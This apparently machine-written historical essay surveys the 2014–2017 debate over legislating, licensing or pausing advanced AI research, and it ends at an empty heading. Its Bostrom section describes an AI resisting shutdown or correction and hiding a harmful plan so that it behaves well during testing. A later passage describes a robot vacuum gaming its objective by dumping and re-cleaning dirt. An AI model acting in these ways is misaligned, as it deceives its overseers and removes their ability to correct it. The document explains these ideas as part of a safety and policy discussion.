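# The mid-2010s debate over regulating or pausing advanced AI research

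## What a law or a moratorium on AI research would have meant in 2015

Between 2014 and 2017, scientists, technology executives, lawyers and government officials argued over whether advanced artificial intelligence (AI) research, meaning work towards systems that match or exceed human ability across many tasks, needed legal safeguards, a moratorium, or neither. Nobody had such a system in 2015, and hardly any country had a law written with AI in mind. Some people wanted a regulator in place before the technology arrived, while others thought the subject premature. In January 2015, many AI researchers signed an open letter to call for more research on keeping AI beneficial.

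### What AI could do

In February 2015 the journal *Nature* published work by DeepMind, a British company that Google had bought the year before, on a program that learned to play games for the Atari 2600, an early home console. The program was given the pixels on the screen and the score, but not the rules. It tried joystick movements, and a neural network (software that adjusts millions of internal numbers in response to examples) gradually learned which ones led to points. Google Research's *From Pixels to Actions* explains that DeepMind scored the results on a scale where random play is 0 and a professional games tester's play is 100.

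*A Survey of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Video Games* (2019) credits the program with human-level performance across 49 games, but that cannot be true of every game. *Beating Atari with Natural Language Guided Reinforcement Learning* (2017) puts it above human level on roughly half of them. Its worst game was Montezuma's Revenge, in which a player has to get a long way before the first reward. After 200 hours of practice, the program had scored no points in that game and did no better than random play.

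Captioning photographs was the other showpiece. Vinyals, Toshev and colleagues (2016), in *Show and Tell*, describe the Google system that shared first place in a 2015 captioning contest with a team from Microsoft. One neural network turns the photograph into a list of numbers, and a second turns the numbers into a sentence, one word at a time. On one standard set of pictures, the system scored 59 on BLEU, which measures how much a caption's wording overlaps with captions that people wrote. The previous best score was 25, and people scored 69. On a stricter version of the measure, the system scored higher than people, 27.7 to 21.7, according to its first write-up, *Show and Tell* (2014).

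Human judges were much less impressed. *Exploring Nearest Neighbor Approaches for Image Captioning* (2015) reports a test in which people compared machine captions with human ones. They rated the captions from a basic caption-writing system as good as the human ones or better in 23.3% of cases. A method that only reused captions from similar photographs reached 27.6%. A more refined caption-writing system did significantly better than the reuse method, though the two had received nearly the same automatic scores.

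AI was already used for narrow tasks outside the laboratory. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems*, the American lawyer Matthew Scherer (2016) lists programs that traded shares, reviewed legal documents, flagged possible terrorists by their faces and translated French newspaper articles into passable English. He notes that even a chess program that made a move nobody expected was still only playing chess.

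Even people who were very worried about the long run agreed with most of this. Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote in *Machine intelligence, part 1* (2015) that forty years had brought little progress on the parts that seem really hard, such as learning and creativity. Including learning was odd, since the Atari paper had shown progress on it that same year. He also wrote that most people in the field thought superhuman machines were many years away. This did not reassure him, because nobody understands human intelligence well enough to tell whether the field is on the wrong track or just one algorithm away.

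### Bostrom's argument

The case for worrying about machines that did not yet exist came largely from *Superintelligence* (2014), by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom. He compares humanity's position beside an AI that far exceeds people in nearly all fields to that of gorillas, whose fate now depends more on humans than on gorillas. Two of his premises appear already in *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012). The first is that intelligence and final goals vary independently, so a brilliant system could have no purpose beyond counting the grains of sand on a beach. The second is that almost any goal gives a capable system reason to stay in operation and keep that goal, since it will probably not achieve the goal if someone switches it off or reprograms it. The system would therefore have reason to resist correction even without malice or fear of death. A passage of the book, reprinted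 as *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, describes what he calls the treacherous turn. Suppose a system's goal is to make the project's sponsor happy. While it is weak, it does this best by being useful and pleasant. Once it is capable enough, it could do this more reliably by putting electrodes in the pleasure centres of the sponsor's brain, and as long as people could still prevent this, hiding the plan would serve the goal too. A dangerous system would then behave as well during testing as a safe one. The argument's conclusion is weaker than its reputation suggests. *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"* (Betz, 2017) reconstructs the argument premise by premise and presents catastrophe as a plausible default outcome if a superintelligence explosion occurs, not as a forecast.

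Timing was the difficult part for lawyers. Scherer distinguishes a local loss of control, in which the people legally responsible for a system can no longer control it, from a general loss, in which no human can. He cites share-trading programs as a mild contemporary example. They act too fast for anyone to intervene, and in the "flash crash" of 2010 the interaction between them had a massive economic effect in a very short time. An exchange can, at least in theory, reverse a trade, but the outcome that Bostrom describes would be irreversible.

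### The instruments

Ex ante regulation applies before harm occurs, and ex post regulation applies afterwards. Under a licensing rule, a company that wants to build one of those share-trading programs needs an authority's permission before it builds the program, or before it sells it. Under research oversight, officials inspect the work as it proceeds. Certification usually comes later, when an examiner tests the finished program against a standard and confirms that it passes. A government can make certification compulsory, which makes it in effect a licence, or it can make certification optional and reward companies that apply. Scherer proposed rewarding them with lighter liability.

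Ex post regulation is mainly liability in court. A company can build what it likes, and anyone its program harms can sue. Under a negligence rule, the victim must show that the company failed to take reasonable care. Under strict liability, the company pays whether or not it was careless. Either rule gives companies a reason to prevent accidents they expect to pay for.

Relying on lawsuits assumes that someone is left to sue and that the defendant can pay. Scherer therefore thought that if self-improving systems with misaligned goals proved more than a theoretical possibility, action would be needed before any harm occurred. He also saw a problem with ordinary systems. Courts ask what a maker could have foreseen, but people build learning systems partly to get answers they did not foresee. His example is C-Path, a program for judging the outlook of cancer patients. In a large study of breast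 cancer, it found that the tissue around the tumour was a better guide than the cancer cells, contrary to prevailing medical thought. If a court found a harmful result equally unforeseeable, the victim might have no one to claim from.

A moratorium stops a defined kind of research for a set time or until some condition is met. Unlike a licence, which lets careful companies continue, it stops them along with the careless ones. It can rest on a statute, a treaty or just an agreement among scientists. Whoever drafts one has to specify which research must stop and what would allow it to resume, and both were hard to define in 2015. The Atari-playing and caption-writing programs relied on the same family of neural networks, so a ban on the technique would also have covered a lot of harmless software. A ban on trying to match human ability would have depended on what researchers said their goals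 were.

### Rules on uses and rules on research

People discussing AI regulation in 2015 often conflated regulation of AI development with restrictions on AI operation, which Scherer treats separately. Laws on when a driverless car may use a public road, where a drone may fly or whether a weapon may choose its own target restrict operation. They do not limit which programs an engineer may train in the laboratory. A law on research applies earlier, before there is a product and perhaps before anyone knows what the product would be. The entrepreneur Elon Musk said in October 2014 that there should be "some regulatory oversight" of AI. He did not specify which kind he meant, though his talk of an existential threat suggests he meant regulation of research.

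This distinction affects how to read almost everything people said in these years. Support for testing rules on cars, for example, is not evidence of support for limits on research. Bostrom's argument is mainly about development. In his story, disaster follows when researchers let a system out of its test environment, after years in which smarter cars and military robots really were safer. Regulators who based their rules on that experience with ordinary products would have drawn the wrong lesson.

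There was little AI law, and nearly all of it governed uses of AI. By Scherer's count, four US states and the District of Columbia had approved driverless cars for the road. Apart from a few state laws on autonomous vehicles and drones, he found that very few laws or regulations addressed the particular problems AI raises, and that virtually no courts had developed standards for who is responsible when an AI system causes harm. Legal scholars had written little about how to regulate AI. He called this a "regulatory vacuum".

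The phrase is a little too strong, as his own article shows. Courts had long ago worked out how to divide liability among the makers of a car's components, and a person injured by a driverless car could sue like anyone else. The law lacked rules written for AI, especially for research. On Scherer's account, an American company that set out to build a superintelligence needed no AI regulator's permission, because none existed.

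### Joy's call for relinquishment

Proposals to limit the research itself were already fifteen years old in 2015. Bill Joy (2000), co-founder and chief scientist of the computer maker Sun Microsystems, called for "relinquishment" in *Why the future doesn't need us*, an essay for the magazine *Wired*. He meant limiting the development of technologies that are too dangerous by limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge. He was concerned about robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology (the building of machines at the scale of molecules) because he thought all three could produce things that copy themselves. He argued that a single release of a self-copying robot or engineered organism could get out of hand, whereas a bomb goes off only once. He added that nuclear weapons had required rare materials and protected information, while the new technologies would require only knowledge,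 which put them within reach of small groups.

Joy rejected the alternatives because defensive shields would be about as dangerous as the things they guarded against, and escape into space would leave most people behind. His model was the United States' unilateral decision to give up biological weapons, along with the 1972 and 1993 treaties against biological and chemical weapons. He acknowledged that the comparison was imperfect because weapons programmes had been largely military, while companies would develop the new technologies for profit. Inspectors would therefore need access to proprietary work on an unprecedented scale. He also wanted scientists and engineers to adopt a code of conduct similar to the Hippocratic oath and to blow the whistle on violations.

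The essay's treatment of AI is thin. Joy thought an intelligent robot possible by 2030, but he based this on a forecast of computing power. He wrote that he had never felt that he was designing an intelligent machine in his own work on software and microprocessors. He named no line of AI research that anyone should stop, and in 2000 it would have been hard to name one. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, whose predictions had first alarmed Joy, replied in *Promise and Peril* (2000) that the developments were inevitable and that ethical guidelines and responsible oversight were the better course.

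### The AAAI panel

Eight years later, in 2008, Eric Horvitz set up a panel of AI researchers to study the long-term future of AI. He was president of the field's scientific society, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), and chaired the panel with Bart Selman of Cornell University. *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 members, including Andrew Ng, Oren Etzioni and Sebastian Thrun. AAAI asked them to consider the value of guidelines for research and of policies that might constrain the behaviour of autonomous systems. The panel could therefore consider limits on research, at least in the form of guidelines.

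The members met in February 2009 at Asilomar in California, where molecular biologists had gathered in 1975 to discuss the risks of recombinant DNA (splicing genes from one organism into another). Horvitz and Selman (2009), in their interim report *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, welcomed the parallel but noted its limits. The biologists had met during a moratorium on their own research and under pressure from sudden advances, whereas AI had made "relatively graceful, ongoing progress" at a pace its own scientists openly called somewhat disappointing.

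The interim report recommended no limits on research. The panel was sceptical overall of a large-scale loss of control and of an intelligence explosion, in which computers design computers more intelligent than themselves. It suggested telling the public how unlikely such outcomes were. Members saw value in more research on understanding and verifying the behaviour of complex systems, and some wanted a better definition of "intelligence explosion" so that people could study its likelihood. The panel discussed nearer-term risks more concretely. Criminals or hostile governments might use AI to build malware that learns about its victims, and lawyers would have to assign liability when an autonomous system did something costly that no one had foreseen.

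The report is only moderate evidence that the radical fears were wrong. It records the mood of a group of eminent researchers but not their reasoning or how many dissented, and they were judging the prospects and dangers of their own field. The mood also changed. In a set of slides titled *Intelligence Explosion*, Selman recalled that in 2009 the general sentiment had been for careful study with no great urgency, and that warnings from outside the field had seemed alarmist. Five years later, he wrote, a good fraction of AI researchers had changed their minds, mainly because machine perception was finally starting to work.

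## Who asked for what between October 2014 and December 2015

### Four warnings

Musk made his remark about oversight on 24 October 2014, while answering an audience question at a symposium of the aeronautics department at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). According to Live Science's *Elon Musk* (2014), he guessed that AI was probably humanity's biggest existential threat. A post by the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge University gives the rest of his answer. He was "increasingly inclined to think" that there should be some oversight, maybe at the national and international level, to make sure that people did not do something very foolish. He then compared AI developers to the man in the stories who is sure he can control the demon he summons.

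Musk was only leaning towards regulation and named no regulator, rule or date, but within three days press reports made his position sound firmer. Salon's *We're summoning the demon* (2014) said he strongly suggested that there must be strict regulations. Kedmey (2014), in *Elon Musk warns artificial intelligence is like 'summoning the demon'*, wrote that he had called for an international regulatory framework. Kedmey's account was closer to what Musk said, since he had at least mentioned the international level. Musk still went further than the other three celebrities whose names soon appeared beside his, because none of them asked for a law.

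Asked about the new software that helped him write, the physicist Stephen Hawking told the BBC on 2 December 2014 that full AI could end the human race. In the BBC's *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind*, he explains that such a machine would redesign itself ever faster, while slow biological evolution would hold humans back. His only demand in the interview was that internet companies do more against terrorists. Rollo Carpenter, who created the chatbot Cleverbot, was more hopeful and told the BBC he expected people to stay in charge for a "decently long time". But he also expected full AI within a few decades, and he granted that nobody could know whether it would help people, ignore them or destroy them.

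Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates joined the debate on 28 January 2015 in a question-and-answer session on Reddit. A user asked how great a threat superintelligence would be and whether encrypting all internet traffic could protect people from it. Quartz's *Bill Gates joins Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking* reprints his answer. Gates thought that machines would first do many jobs without being superintelligent, which should be good if people managed it well, but that a few decades later their intelligence would be a concern. He said he did not understand why some people were not concerned. He did not address encryption, the only protective measure in the question.

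When Gates returned to Reddit in March 2016, a user asked whether he agreed with Musk and Hawking that AI was an existential threat and should be regulated, although Hawking had not called for regulation when he spoke to the BBC. *Bill Gates on Reddit* (Hutt, 2016) reports that Gates had not seen "any concrete proposal on how you would do the regulation" but thought it worth discussing. Sam Altman had published a sketch of one a year earlier. Gates's reason for concern had also shifted. He now worried about a few people controlling a platform with extreme intelligence, a view he said he shared with Musk and Hawking. Hawking's warning to the BBC had been about machines replacing people, whoever owns them. A regulator would need to watch different things depending on whether the concern was monopoly or self-improving software.

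Steve Wozniak, the co-founder of Apple, is the weakest example of the four, since neither of the views he expressed in 2015 came with a proposal for action. TVWeek's *Steve Wozniak on Humanity’s Grim Outlook* (2015) reports that in March he told the *Australian Financial Review* that computers would take over from humans, "no question". Even then he supported pushing technology forward, according to the blog Afflictor. By June he had changed his mind about the danger. Snyder (2015), in *Apple’s co-founder*, reports that he told a conference in Texas that he "got over" his fear. He now thought robots would be in charge in a few hundred years and would look after people much as people look after dogs, because the robots would know they had to preserve nature.

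### The meeting in Puerto Rico

Researchers organised separately, though Musk was soon involved. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a volunteer group founded in Boston in 2014, held a private conference in San Juan, Puerto Rico, from 2 to 5 January 2015. Jaan Tallinn, a founder of Skype, helped pay for it. The organising committee included DeepMind's three founders, Google's director of research Peter Norvig, and Horvitz and Selman, who had chaired the AAAI panel six years before. The group photograph's caption lists 79 people. FLI kept the press out and promised not to share anyone's talk without permission, so most of what outsiders know comes from the programme, in FLI's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015), and from slides that some speakers released.

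The last morning included a session on law, with Kent Walker, Google's general counsel, on the panel. Its listed questions were how legislators should improve the law "to best protect the AI industry and consumers", who should be liable when an autonomous system goes wrong, and how to deal with criminal uses of AI and with military and financial systems. These mostly concerned what Scherer calls the operation of AI, rather than its development. The evening before, Bostrom, Selman, Tallinn and Musk had spoken in a session called "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?". The questions there covered likely outcomes, containing the resulting system and whether anyone could make it friendly, but not whether anyone should forbid it.

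### The open letter

The meeting produced an open letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*. The first two of its four paragraphs describe progress in the field and say that the benefits could be huge, perhaps including the end of disease and poverty. The third calls for "expanded research aimed at ensuring that increasingly capable AI systems are robust and beneficial". The last says that some useful research projects can start today. The letter does not use the words "regulation", "risk" or "superintelligence". It mentions law once, in a list of disciplines that the research should draw on, alongside economics and philosophy.

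BBC News headlined its 12 January report "Experts pledge to rein in AI research", but the signatories had pledged nothing and had asked for more research. CSER's director, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, came closer to asking for legal change than the letter did. In *The Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2015), he asked how society must update its legal, economic and ethical systems, and whether courts could assign blame after a crash involving a self-driving car. But he wanted lawyers, economists and engineers to analyse these questions together, and he proposed no specific rule. He thought human-level AI was at least decades and possibly centuries away, and that people needed that time to prepare.

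The web page for the Future of Life Institute's (FLI) open letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), is now dated 28 October 2015, but the letter was public by 11 January, when CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015) reproduced its full text. FLI's announcement of its grants is headed 1 July but also shows 28 October as its publication date, so the institute probably moved a batch of old pages to a new website that day.

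On 11 January the letter had over 70 signatures from AI scientists and safety researchers. When the AAAI's magazine reprinted it at the end of the year, as a letter from Russell, Dietterich and colleagues (2015), the editor counted nearly 7,000. FLI's page gives two later, undated figures, "over 8,000" in the text and 11,251 on a counter. The growth is weak evidence about expert opinion because anyone could sign, and the magazine's editor found film-makers, artists and students among the signatories.

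Stuart Russell of Berkeley, a co-author of the standard AI textbook, signed the letter first, followed by Tom Dietterich, the president of AAAI, and then Horvitz and Selman. Other early signatories included DeepMind's founders, the leading neural network researchers Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, and Musk, Hawking and Wozniak. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had spent years arguing that superintelligence could destroy humanity, signed, and so did Oren Etzioni, head of the Allen Institute for AI, who thought that idea was giving his field a bad name. Neither camp had a reason to refuse the letter's request. Bloomberg reported in February 2015 that the physicist Max Tegmark, a founder of FLI, had circulated the letter to find common ground between them.

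A signature is poor evidence that the signatory was alarmed. Horvitz, the third to sign, said a few days before Gates's remarks on Reddit that he "fundamentally" did not believe AI presented any great risks, according to The Week's *Bill Gates*.

### The research they wanted

The attached document, *Research priorities for robust and beneficial artificial intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2015), describes the proposed work. It was drafted with help from many conference participants. Most of it is about computer science, and it divides the problems into verification, validity, security and control. Verification means proving that a program meets its formal specification. Validity concerns whether the specification itself was good. Suppose an engineer tells a robot vacuum cleaner that can empty its own container to clean up as much dirt as possible. The robot can score highly by repeatedly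 dumping and cleaning up the same dirt. The engineer should have specified a clean floor. Security means keeping out people who would manipulate the system, and control means being able to correct the system once it is operating.

For the long term, "Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" took up Bostrom's worry that a capable system would resist attempts to switch it off or alter it. The paper called for work on "corrigible" systems, which would not resist, and on secure containers for systems that might turn out badly. It justified the expense by comparing it with home insurance. A homeowner does not need to think a fire likely to buy a policy, and the chance of human-level AI only had to be more than negligible to justify a modest amount of research. The comparison does not support a moratorium, which would cost much more, and the paper did not use it to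 argue for one.

The pages on law and ethics in "Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" consist almost entirely of questions. One is which liability rules would let the public benefit from self-driving cars, since makers whose cars halved the roughly 40,000 annual road deaths in the United States might face 20,000 lawsuits rather than thanks. Another is whether lawyers should treat AI as a branch of internet law or separately. The paper mentions law professor Ryan Calo's proposal for a Federal Robotics Commission, but only as one example of how a government could bring in expertise. It also notes that some organisations wanted to ban autonomous weapons, and raises the question of whether anyone could define autonomy precisely enough for a ban and then enforce it.

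Russell, Dewey and Tegmark addressed regulation most directly in a short list of tests for judging any policy. The tests include whether an authority could verify and enforce compliance, whether the policy would reduce risk without stifling desirable technology, and whether it could adapt as circumstances changed. Someone could have applied these tests to a licensing scheme or a moratorium in 2015, but the three left that work to researchers.

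### The grants

Within days, on 15 January 2015, Musk gave FLI $10 million for a research programme. Robohub's *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial* (2015) quotes him as saying that he agreed with the leading researchers who thought AI safety important. CSER (2015) announced that most of the money would go to technical research and the rest to fields such as economics, law, ethics and policy. Musk had wanted oversight in October, and he never said that funding research replaced it. The two are compatible.

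FLI received almost 300 proposals, and on 1 July it chose 37 teams to share about $7 million over three years (Tegmark, 2015, *And the winners are…*). Up to $6 million came from Musk's gift, which he had restricted to $2 million a year. The Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-maker that had recently chosen AI risk as a priority, added $1,186,000 because it thought good proposals would otherwise go unfunded. Three projects were on AI systems that learn what people prefer by watching how they behave. A Carnegie Mellon team would work on systems that explain their decisions, and a group at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California would study how to keep superintelligent systems in line with human interests.

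Policy research received a substantial share of the grant money. The Oxford and Cambridge centres were to use about $1.5 million, roughly a fifth of the total, to run a joint centre for what Oxford University's *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research* (2015) describes as policy and technical research. Another $136,000 went to a study of how to keep AI weapons under "meaningful human control". Oxford Martin School's *Musk aims to save world from evil AI* includes a warning that "unregulated and unconstrained development" could be dangerous, which is about the closest thing to a case for rules in the publicity for the grants.

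The second funder, Open Philanthropy, had the opposite worry. *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015) lists among its staff's reservations that any work in this field might draw attention to it and so bring on "counterproductive regulation". Staff expected the grant to lower that risk on balance, and went ahead. So not everyone who funded safety research in 2015 was trying to prepare for a regulator. Staff also acknowledged a weakness in the programme. FLI had told finalists that requests below $100,000 stood a better chance, some strong applicants withdrew, and deep learning, the work with large neural networks behind the Atari program and the captioning systems, ended up somewhat under-represented.

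### The letter on autonomous weapons

AI researchers asked for one prohibition in 2015, a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control. FLI released a second open letter calling for the ban on 28 July, at an international AI conference in Buenos Aires. The letter defined autonomous weapons as those that select and engage targets without human intervention. The ban would cover an armed quadcopter that searches for and kills people who meet certain criteria, but not cruise missiles or drones whose pilots choose every target remotely. Thousands of people had signed by mid-August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Summer 2015 Newsletter* (2015). The signatories included Russell, Hassabis, LeCun, Etzioni, Musk, Hawking and Wozniak.

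FLI's newsletter calls this a ban on the "development" of such weapons, so in one sense it would have restricted research. But whether a machine was banned would have depended on its purpose. The software that lets a drone recognise a person would have stayed legal in a rescue drone, and no company would have had to stop making its systems more capable. The signatories backed the ban partly to protect their own field. The letter compared them to chemists and biologists, who had supported treaties against chemical and biological weapons, and warned that AI weapons could cause a public backlash and deprive society of the benefits of AI.

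In January 2015, Russell, Dewey and Tegmark asked whether anyone could define autonomy for a ban on autonomous weapons, or enforce such a ban. The July 2015 letter gave a short definition and left enforcement to governments, which had still not agreed on a ban ten years later.

### OpenAI and the dispute over openness

In the last important move of 2015, Musk and Altman announced OpenAI on 11 December. They would co-chair the non-profit laboratory, and its backers promised $1 billion. Ilya Sutskever, a Google researcher who had attended the Puerto Rico conference, became its research director. OpenAI was to build advanced AI and spread the benefits as widely as possible. Earlier in the year Altman had proposed that governments supervise developers, but he and Musk asked governments for nothing in December. Their plan for OpenAI relied on competition between many AI systems.

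Musk and Altman set out that reasoning in an interview with the journalist Steven Levy. Altman expected OpenAI's work to surpass human intelligence, and said that anything the group developed would be available to everyone. Levy asked whether this would also empower a villain. Altman replied that most people are good and together contain the bad ones. He said that many AI systems would contain an occasional bad one in the same way, but that nothing could counteract a single dominant system if it went wrong or fell into the wrong hands. He also said that people who adapted OpenAI's work would not have to share the result. That weakens the argument, because a rich company could take everything OpenAI published, add secret improvements and stay ahead.

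The psychiatrist Scott Alexander attacked the plan that same month in *Should AI Be Open?*, a post on his blog Slate Star Codex that quoted the interview at length. He imagined a careful developer who works out how to build a superintelligence and publishes the findings, but waits to run it until testing is done. A careless developer then downloads the findings and runs the system immediately. Alexander argued that publication would therefore let the most careless person in the world decide when such a system is first run. He accepted that openness could make sense if AI improved slowly and its owners could easily control it, since the main question would then be who owned it. But he thought publishing the plans would be reckless if a system could go from the level of a cow to far beyond human ability in a month, or if nobody knew how to control it. He saw no reason to be confident of the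 safer case.

His argument also has a weakness. One reason he gave for not fearing an AI monopoly was that the government would break up a company that grew too powerful, or pass "a complicated regulation" against abuses. Officials would need to see what a company was building and act in time. In December 2015 no agency had that job, and openness was partly an attempt to manage without one.

OpenAI's founders shared some of Alexander's doubts. In January 2016, Sutskever emailed Musk that it would make sense to become less open as the technology came closer, and Musk agreed. OpenAI published the emails in 2024.

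### The Asilomar principles

FLI held its second conference in January 2017 at Asilomar, where the AAAI panel had met in 2009. The conference produced the most formal statement of FLI's work, a list of 23 principles. Participants debated a draft list and kept only the principles that at least 90% of them supported.

The Asilomar AI Principles go further than the 2015 letter because they cover how developers should behave as well as what researchers should study. One is that teams should cooperate so that they do not cut corners on safety. Another is that an arms race in lethal autonomous weapons should be avoided. Under the most restrictive, systems designed to improve or copy themselves in a way that could rapidly increase their quality or quantity must be subject to strict safety and control measures. Rules on research usually begin with a requirement like this, but the principle does not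 specify who would write the measures or check them. A laboratory could endorse all 23 principles without asking anyone for permission to do its work. Each principle needed the support of at least 90% of participants, which helps to explain this, because just over a tenth of them could block any proposal for a regulator.

### The sceptics

Four well-known researchers publicly responded to the warnings during this period. The table lists their statements with the others in date order.

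| Who | Date and venue | What they asked for or opposed |
|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk | 24 October 2014, MIT symposium | Leaned towards "some regulatory oversight" |
| Rodney Brooks, roboticist | 10 November 2014, blog of his company Rethink Robotics | Opposed worrying about malevolent AI in the next few hundred years |
| Stephen Hawking | 2 December 2014, BBC interview | Warned of human extinction; asked for no measure on AI |
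| Oren Etzioni, Allen Institute for AI | 9 December 2014, online magazine *Backchannel* | Opposed the claim that AI would exterminate people |
| Open letter | January 2015, online | Asked for research on robust and beneficial AI |
| Bill Gates | 28 January 2015, Reddit | Expressed concern; asked for no measure |
| Yann LeCun, Facebook | 18 February 2015, *IEEE Spectrum* interview | Opposed predictions of runaway exponential progress |
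| Andrew Ng, Baidu | 19 March 2015, Nvidia conference in California | Opposed worrying now about killer robots |
| Steve Wozniak | March 2015, *Australian Financial Review* | Expressed fear, which he withdrew in June; asked for no measure |
| Open letter on weapons | 28 July 2015, AI conference in Buenos Aires | Asked for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons |
| OpenAI | 11 December 2015, online | Promised open research; asked governments for nothing |

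The sceptics were disputing a forecast, and none of these four replies was mainly about regulation. Brooks thought people had mistaken real progress on one narrow part of AI for progress towards a machine with intentions of its own. LeCun pointed out that growth which later levels off looks exponential at first. Etzioni distinguished intelligence from autonomy, arguing that a program can be very good at a task without being free to decide what to do next. If they were right, a law against runaway AI would have nothing to regulate for a long time. But that would have little bearing on laws about cars or weapons, or on whether safety research was worth funding.

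Etzioni and LeCun both signed the January letter and the call for a weapons ban, although neither is named in the caption to the Puerto Rico photograph. Etzioni objected to talk of AI exterminating humanity, but he had been interested in AI safety for years. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark quote a paper he wrote with Daniel Weld, which argued that society would reject autonomous agents "unless we have some credible means of making them safe".

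Ng's objection was the easiest to use against legislation. He compared the fear of killer robots to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. He argued that the problem was too distant for anyone to work on usefully, though he did not claim it could never arise. Someone who agreed that it was too early for useful research on the problem would probably also think it too early for a statute.

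## Whether it was too early to legislate

Andrew Ng, then chief scientist of the Chinese search company Baidu, had explained his Mars comparison in an interview in late February 2015, a few weeks before the conference in California. In Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, he says that people may colonise Mars in a few hundred years and that pollution there may then kill many of them, but "it's just not productive to work on that right now". He says AI that turns evil might be hundreds or thousands of years away. He was still making the comparison two years later, in a talk reported by Stanford Graduate School of Business (2017).

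Ng was explaining how he spent his own time, not advising a legislature. As an argument about legislation, his view needs an extra premise:

1. AI that could threaten humanity is many decades away, and perhaps centuries.
2. Until it is closer, nobody can tell how it will work, so rules written now would be aimed at the wrong thing.
3. Once it is closer, legislators will see the danger and still have time to act.
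4. Legislators should therefore wait.

Ng argued that the danger was remote and that people knew little about it. His conclusion also depends on there being time to legislate later, which he did not argue. Without that premise, his argument shows that an early law would probably be bad, but not that a better one would be passed before the danger arrived.

Ng's evidence came from machine translation. Programs that translated between English and Chinese had processed far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, yet they translated much worse than people who had seen a fraction of it. He concluded that people learn very differently, and that human-level AI would need "significantly different algorithms and ideas". He was right about the gap, but his inference was weaker than it looked, because an inefficient method can still succeed with enough data and computing power. Today's language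 models also need far more text than a person does, but they translate much better than the programs of 2015.

Ng also said that he saw no path from current software to sentience or evil, but Bostrom's argument requires neither. Ng did not think all of AI's effects were remote. He expected smart machines to displace workers faster than industrialisation had displaced farm labourers, and the Mars comparison is no reason for a government to wait before dealing with that displacement.

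### Russell's reply

Stuart Russell answered Ng in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* (2019). Ng had talked only about when the danger would arrive, but Russell argued that the right time to start worrying about a serious problem also depends on how long the solution will take. If astronomers found a large asteroid on course to hit the Earth in 2069, he wrote, nobody would wait until 2068 to start work.

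Russell also objected to Ng's comparison because nobody is trying to move billions of people to Mars, while companies and governments are spending heavily to make AI more capable. He thought a better comparison would be a plan to move the human race to Mars without considering what people would breathe, drink or eat there. In his book *Human Compatible*, he imagines an alien civilisation e-mailing humanity to say that it will arrive in 30 to 50 years. As TIME retells it, the aliens get an automatic out-of-office reply.

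The asteroid is an easier case than AI because astronomers could calculate its path and engineers would know roughly what they had to deflect. Ng complained that nobody knew what the dangerous AI would be like. Russell answered that the fault is already visible. Researchers build machines to pursue a fixed objective, people cannot specify their objectives completely, and a very capable machine would pursue the faulty objective it was given. If he is right, people can do useful work long before such a machine exists.

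In 2014, Stuart Russell wrote that no one in the field was calling for regulation of basic research, which seemed to him both infeasible and misdirected, and that he wanted researchers to change their goals instead. He was contributing to a discussion on the website Edge of *The Myth Of AI*, in which the computer scientist Lanier (2014) had argued that talk of an AI takeover distracted people from the physical devices that do the harm. Lanier wanted society to control small drones that can kill people, because they are just as deadly whether a teenager or an algorithm directs them. Russell's contribution, which CSER's *Stuart Russell argues for a new approach to AI risk* (2014) announced that December, defended the concern about AI itself.

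By 2023 Russell had signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause on advanced AI experiments. He told a World Economic Forum podcast that the technology was moving very fast, that governments tend to move slowly and that the regulation to go with it did not exist. He had made the same point about lead time in his reply to Ng, but his view of what people needed to prepare had changed. Someone can therefore accept all of that reply and still think, as Russell did in 2014, that legislation was the wrong kind of preparation.

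To show how suddenly the danger might come, Dafoe and Russell (2016), in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, recall that on 11 September 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the prospect of getting energy from atoms as "moonshine". Less than 24 hours later, Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. The story is a good reason not to trust an expert who says "never", but it is a poorer guide to how often such experts are wrong, because few people retell the cases in which a dismissal proved correct. Building a bomb also took another twelve years, so a government that had noticed Szilard's idea would have had some time to respond.

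### The Collingridge dilemma

Each side was describing half of a problem that David Collingridge, of the University of Aston, had set out in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. He wrote of young technologies that "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen". By the time a technology's effects are plain, industries and habits have grown up around it, and change is slow and expensive. One of his examples is a British royal commission on the motor car in the first decade of the twentieth century, which thought the worst problem was the dust that cars threw up from untarred roads.

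People who wanted to wait could cite the royal commission. A legislature that tried to control dangerous AI in 2015 might well have written rules for robots, or for programs that rewrite their own code, and missed the chatbots that came first. The later history of the car offered an argument for acting early. Once companies have invested billions in a kind of AI and their customers depend on it, a legislature that wants to restrict it has to overcome opposition from both.

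The dilemma alone does not show which mistake is worse. Collingridge advised people to prefer decisions that are easy to correct if they turn out to be wrong. For AI, this advice counts against a detailed permanent statute, but also against doing nothing if the technology will be hard to change later. A law that expires after five years unless the legislature renews it would fit the advice better than either.

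A legislature can repeal a bad statute, but nobody can reverse the loss of control Bostrom describes. For anyone who gives that scenario a serious probability, passing a clumsy law early is a smaller mistake than acting too late. Such a law can still do significant harm, and it becomes harder to repeal as agencies and the companies that have learned to comply with it acquire reasons to keep it.

### What experts expected

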